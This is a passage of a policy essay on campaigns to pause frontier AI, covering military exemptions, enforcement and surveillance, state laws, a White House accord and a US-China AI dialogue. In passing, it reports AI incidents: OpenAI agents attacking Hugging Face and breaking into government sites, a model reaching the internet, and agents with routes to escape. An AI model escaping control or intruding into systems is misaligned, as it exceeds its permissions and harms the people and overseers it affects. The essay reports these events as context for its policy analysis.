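Transformer suggests that this may have been foreseeable, because a small technical community sounded the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. If so, one alternative to quieter warnings is a movement that gives frightened people ordinary things to do, such as lobbying and voting. That might prevent more violence than a movement that asks chief executives to promise a pause if everybody else pauses too. But a larger movement also reaches more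 unstable people, and two cases are too few to show which effect is bigger.

### Rivalry between states

There is no evidence that calls for a pause have sharpened the rivalry between the United States and China. The American chip controls began in October 2022, five months before the open letter, and both governments had long regarded AI as strategically important. Trump objects loudly to international rules, and did so again in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He gave the familiar reason that regulation would stifle the technology, and he would probably have said the same without any campaign for a pause.

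### Military exemptions and the power to enforce

Bostrom fears that a pause with an exemption for national security would push AI work into the armed forces. Existing AI rules contain similar exemptions. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. SB 53 more narrowly excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

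No known project has moved into the military to use these exemptions, so there is no evidence that this harm has occurred. Current laws give developers little reason to move, because they allow civilian companies to train models of any size. The European exemption is also limited by the word "exclusively", so a company that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has to follow the rules for the public version. American AI companies do work for the Pentagon, but for money and influence rather than to escape regulation.

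If an actual pause banned civilian training runs but not military ones, exempt projects would be the only legal employers for people who wanted to build frontier models. Legislators have readily included such exemptions in the laws passed so far, so a national moratorium could plausibly contain one too. Its drafters could reduce this risk by applying the moratorium to all training runs, whoever pays for them.

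There is also no evidence yet of harm from enforcement, because nobody has enforced a pause on AI. Concentrated power is still Carlsmith's most salient worry about restraint. He is fairly relaxed about domestic regulators. The American aviation authority, for example, can ground an aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers can still compete. No neutral authority can play that role internationally, so rival states may merge their work into one project, or one state may gain enough military power to impose the limits on everyone else.

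Enforcing limits on algorithms might also require surveillance that Carlsmith calls extremely scary. He calculates that if algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho's team estimated, a rogue project with a tenth of a halted leader's computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. To be confident that no such project existed, governments would have to watch researchers as well as data centres.

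In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, a critic of his list points out that governments already control nuclear material and chemical and biological weapons without global totalitarianism. This is a good reply for controls on chips and large buildings, but a weaker one for controls on research. The biological comparison also partly supports Carlsmith. The treaty against biological weapons had no effective inspections, which spared scientists some surveillance but allowed the Soviet Union to run a huge secret programme. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several bodies, making them publish what they do, and giving their powers an expiry date.

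### Money, institutions and state laws

Bostrom thinks a failed campaign for a pause might still win funding for safety work. Britain's taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute, is the clearest candidate for an example. The funding and the institute are documented, but it is plausible, not established, that the pause letter contributed to them, since the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also speaking directly to the government.

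Campaigners had more influence on the state laws, though they were not calling for a pause. Safety groups helped promote SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. He then asked a panel of experts for advice, and a year later SB 53 became law with lighter duties. This sequence resembles the mechanism Bostrom describes, in which a failed demand makes a milder one easier to accept. But SB 53 gives the state no power to halt a dangerous training run.

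More state laws may follow. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress. They report that Democrats gained six governorships in November 2026, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more states. But many of the winning candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance, and laws on those issues would do little to slow research on superintelligence.

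### The White House accord

In September 2026 Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. AP reports that the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety auditors. It leaves room for later regulation, though Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

The accord increases outside scrutiny, at least on paper. It is not a step towards a pause, because no signatory agreed to slow down. It could even make a pause harder to get if politicians treat it as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Senator Elizabeth Warren still says Congress has to pass laws, and cites the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a reason.

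### The dialogue between the United States and China

AI came up in the trade consultations before the September summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two leaders agreed to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

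Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, listed the aims of the dialogue in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and warning each other of serious incidents. His list does not include slowing development. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report published on the day of the meeting, says the two sides still had to settle the details of the channel for incident warnings.

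Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and reports that he promised to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Xinhua, which Rediff cites, reported only that Xi wanted the countries to cooperate on security risks and keep AI under human control.

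VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Two years earlier, Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers more decisions but is harder to hold anyone to. It also concerns the use of AI rather than its development.

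The dialogue is still useful to people who want a joint pause, because officials who already exchange warnings and testing methods would have less to work out in an emergency. But American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, before most of the campaigns, and those talks did not lead to an agreement on the pace of development.

### Campaigns and the incidents behind them

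The accord, the dialogue and the Sanders–Casar bill all came within about two months of the Pacing the Frontier letter, but the letter's influence is hard to separate from that of AI incidents in the same period. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face a week before the letter, and another OpenAI model reached the internet on 20 September. Incidents like these frighten politicians directly and also give campaigners material. Veja links the governments' concern about unsupervised AI agents to reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into Australian and American government sites.

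One rough test is to compare calls that followed an incident with calls that didn't. The October 2025 statement had far more signatures than the 2026 letter, but no dramatic incident came just before it, and little changed in the next few months. This suggests that incidents matter more than signatures. The comparison is weak, though, because the 2026 signatories built the systems they were warning about, and those systems had become much more capable by then.

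Credit for new rules also cannot always be divided between a campaign and other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident alone would give a 20 per cent chance of new rules, a campaign alone 5 per cent, and the two together 50 per cent. Without the campaign the chance would fall by 30 points, and without the incident by 45. These losses add up to 75 points, more than the original 50, because each cause makes the other more effective. A campaign that seems to achieve nothing for two years may have supplied the proposal that politicians turn to after an incident.

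Individual decisions are a little easier to trace. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the danger of losing control of superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari reposted it and called on Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The essay clearly prompted her to speak, though she may already have held that view. Other political pressure had nothing to do with safety warnings. AP reports that demands for action grew in early December after Huang testified about his affair with a suspected Chinese spy.

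### Whether to ask for an imperfect pause

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if the whole world shared his views, it would pause general improvements in AI, the building of the most useful hardware, and the relevant research on algorithms. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers continued on their course. But he feared that advocates would get a partial pause instead, in which work moved abroad, algorithms and chips kept improving, or careful people obeyed while careless ones raced ahead. If people then ended the pause because they decided its advocates had raised a false alarm, progress could be much faster than before.

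Karnofsky thought that if the public broadly supported it, a moratorium passed by Congress on training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good. He thought this held even if enforcement was weak at first, other countries had not joined and the law did not restrict hardware, because the moratorium would show the world how serious the danger was. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if the next government was likely to cancel it, enforcement was patchy, and hardware and algorithms kept advancing. He stressed that he had little confidence in either judgement.

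Later events have supported his worry about executive orders. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, even though it only called for reports. In the new Congress, Democrats can't override a veto alone, so a federal pause before 2029 would almost certainly need Trump's consent. If he imposed one by executive order, he or a later president could easily reverse it.

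Karnofsky preferred to start with responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to stop under stated conditions, because people who disagree about the danger could all support them. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also foresaw that governments might write such policies into law instead of doing more. SB 53 comes close to that, since it makes developers follow frameworks they write themselves. Anthropic then dropped its promise to pause, which weakens the case for choosing company promises over legislation.

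Carlsmith argues that if opponents of restraint admit that humanity would die in some realistic scenarios unless AI development slowed down, then refusing to prepare for a slowdown means planning to die in those scenarios. He answers the common objection that countries will never cooperate with an example in which extinction is 50 per cent likely if your country rushes to superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If you expect the rival to rush, rushing first lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent. If you expect it to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 per cent. A politician who insists that the other side is certain to cheat can therefore help to cause the race.

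Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom overstates the harm of waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent, whereas Bostrom's basic model uses 2.5 per cent. With the lower rate, the best delay in Bostrom's 20 per cent example is 8.6 years instead of 3.2, though Carlsmith doesn't make this calculation. The lower rate is probably too low, because the world's population is young and its death rate will rise as it ages. But if the best delay is longer than Bostrom thinks, a campaign for a delay can risk more political damage and still be worthwhile.

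Carlsmith is nearly as critical of some campaigners. He objects to those who want a pause to last until there is something like proof, or an overwhelming consensus, that AI is safe, because people still face other dangers in the meantime. The October 2025 statement comes close to requiring this standard. Carlsmith also disagrees that people worried about AI should give up technical safety research and work only for a ban.

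*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* goes further and denies that slower development would bring more care or better decisions, because advocates of slowing down never explain how it would. This is too strong, since OpenAI used its 11-day halt to find and fix several ways for its agents to escape. But the essay is right that delay alone guarantees nothing, and a campaign that asks for time without saying who will do what with it is open to this objection.

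The critic who answered Bostrom item by item objects instead that most of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail. In the critic's view, cheating, relocation and loopholes mean that nobody really paused, so they can't count against a pause that works. But the list explicitly covers efforts to bring about a pause, and campaigners can't ensure that their efforts will succeed. The critic is more convincing on the economy, because a halt to frontier development seems unlikely to cause a recession if existing models stay in use. However, a commenter on Karnofsky's essay observed that a pause that also stopped chip production would break up much of Nvidia's business and hit the stock market hard.

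Another commenter proposed skipping legislation and making AI research so disreputable that staff, investors and suppliers would leave. Someone who replied agreed that this could work, but compared it to the methods of anti-vaccine campaigners. They guessed that AI would end up like nuclear fission, not worth the hassle and with "no way to unring the alarm bell". A stigma that lasting would be an advantage for people who never want superintelligence to arrive, but it gives those who want a few years of safety work first a reason to campaign for a law that includes a way to end the pause.
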